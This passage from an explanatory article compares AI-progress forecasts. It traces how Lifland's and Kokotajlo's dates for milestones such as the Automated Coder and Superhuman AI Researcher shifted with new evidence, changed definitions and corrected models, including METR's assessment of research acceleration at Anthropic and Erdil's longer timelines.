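| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No tests and only vague instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| An AI company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum** | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Adding medians gives only a rough total, but it shows where the forecasters disagreed. The FutureSearch pair allowed less time than Lifland did for AI to handle long tasks, but about two and a half times as long for everything else. There was little data on these other factors, apart from cost and speed.

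For example, Lifland's estimate of the gap for vague instructions is a guess, though he made it explicit in a reasonable way. He started by guessing that taking away tests and repeated attempts would delay AI by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10 because vague work is harder still, and then by 10% to 50% because AI would already have learned some of the skill from large projects. He had OpenAI's o3-mini combine the ranges, got 0.8 to 45 months, and kept the answer because it seemed about right.

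In May 2025, Lifland revised both models after feedback from a reader, Peter Johnson. The horizon method's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the other model's median moved from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research, which accounted for 13 of the 18 months in the horizon method. The milestone and the AI models he started from stayed the same. Correcting the calculation moved the date by more than most of the definitional choices in the first table would at the faster rate.

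### Changing milestones, changing dates

The AI Futures Project has since used several other milestones, so its dates aren't a single series:

- An *Automated Coder* (AC) exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) exists, roughly, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.
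- A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| April 2025 | Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | AC | Early 2032 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | AC | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | AC | Mid-2030 |
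| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | SAR | Probably during 2027 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

The Automated Coder definition has no 30-fold requirements and no limit on computing, and the project calls the superhuman coder a somewhat stronger milestone. Lifland's date still moved later, from 2030 for the superhuman coder to early 2032 for the easier Automated Coder. He must therefore have pushed back his expectations during 2025 by more than the difference between the two dates.

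In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved both men's dates forward by about a year and a half. Most of the reasons it gives are evidence, including METR's new version of its test, results for three new models, and shorter estimates of the doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimate fell from 5.5 months to 4.

But Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By the delay formula, that change brings the date forward by about six months at his new doubling time, or a third of his revision. The true share is probably smaller. With purely exponential growth, the faster doubling time alone would have brought the date forward by around 20 months, more than the whole revision, so growth in the project's model must be faster than exponential, which shrinks the effect of both changes. Kokotajlo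 kept the same definition of an Automated Coder but changed his view of which measurement corresponds to it.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also have a method that needs no required horizon. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they compared their scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July they had raised this estimate to 75%. The scenario allows 1.75 years from its publication to automated coding. At 75% of the pace that takes 2.33 years, which gives mid-2027, and at 65% it takes about four months longer. This difference comes entirely from evidence, although the method assumes that progress will keep following the scenario's path at a constant fraction of its speed.

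In a reply published by the AI Futures Project, Lifland was asked why his dates differed from Kokotajlo's. He mentioned their assumptions about the required horizon, including how to count work that many people do in parallel. He thought the biggest difference outside the model was intuition. Kokotajlo felt that progress in coding agents was leading to an Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028, while to Lifland progress felt slower.

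### Replacing the time horizon

By August 2026 the forecasters were unhappy with the time horizon as a measure. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* says it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The forecasters now prefer *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1.

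Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The delay formula works here too:

$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

That gives May 2028. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds only three or four months, so the date depends much less on the definition than it did with time horizons. Measuring uplift is now harder than defining the milestone. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study, would push it back to spring 2030.

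A reader of the update objected that a speed-up for human programmers, however large, doesn't show that AI can work without them. The objection is fair, because people might remain essential for a small part of the work. To address this, the full model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, but there is least evidence for this in the last few tasks.

OpenAI has asked its researchers a question closer to the definition of an Automated Coder, which requires that a company would rather lose all its software engineers than its coding agents. The median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. The survey covered research teams and a short period, so the 40% doesn't measure how close the milestone is, but repeating the question would show whether the answer is approaching 100%.

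Estimates based on uplift, time horizons and company revenue gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. The authors found this somewhat encouraging, but acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that fit their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from a simpler uplift model before choosing his inputs.

The August update also changed what the dates mean. The forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Earlier documents implied that the dates allowed for such delays, but the AI Futures Project says some of its authors hadn't adjusted for them. Differences between forecasts made before and after the August 2026 update therefore reflect the new definition, by a small but unknown amount, as well as changes in the forecasters' views.

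### The November revision

The largest recent change came from evidence that outsiders can't fully check. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, but it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

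Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. In August he had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, but in the update all the authors expected one in 2027. The milestone is the same in both forecasts, so this revision of about a year or more is due to evidence. Comparing Lifland's April date of mid-2030 for an Automated Coder with 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher would understate how far his views had moved, because the AI researcher is the harder milestone.

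The forecast date for the same milestone still depended on the method. It was February 2027 when the authors kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, July or September 2027 when they extrapolated AI's research judgement, and mid-2028 when they extrapolated the speed-up that staff report. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Naam objects that the project's recent forecasts, like METR's chart, overestimate what AI can do in real research.

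Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, accepts the direction of the change but not its full size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also notes that people discussing "timelines" often mean different milestones.

### 2027 or 2040

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation. The AI Futures Project's 2027 date is for AI that can replace the researchers at an AI company. These are different events, so the 13-year gap between the dates does not measure how much the forecasters disagree. Full automation presumably also includes physical work and every other job.

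Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports Erdil's and Kokotajlo's views on the same milestone, an intelligence explosion that produces, before 2029, AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil gives it about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%, a difference neither thought was huge. In the summary, Patel also writes that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. In the conversation itself, Kokotajlo said that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress would probably accelerate a lot afterwards.

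They disagree about the "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI finds ways to do more with a fixed amount of computing and data, the improved AI finds further ways, and the loop continues long enough to produce perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10–20% chance in the next three years.

This disagreement also determines how much definitions matter to each of them. If the loop works as Kokotajlo expects, AI that outperforms every expert arrives soon after AI that automates research, so swapping one milestone for the other moves his date by months. Without the loop, the same swap could move the date by many years, as in the slowing row of the earlier table.

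For 2027, Erdil also predicts AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and AI that can control robots to do simple tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. Success at these wouldn't favour either man's view much, since Kokotajlo presumably expects at least as much. The milestone they both forecast, AI surpassing every human expert, is more informative. If that happens before 2029, it will favour Kokotajlo's view by a factor of at least 2.5 (50% against 20%). If it doesn't, that will favour Erdil's by a factor of at least 1.6 (80% against 50%).
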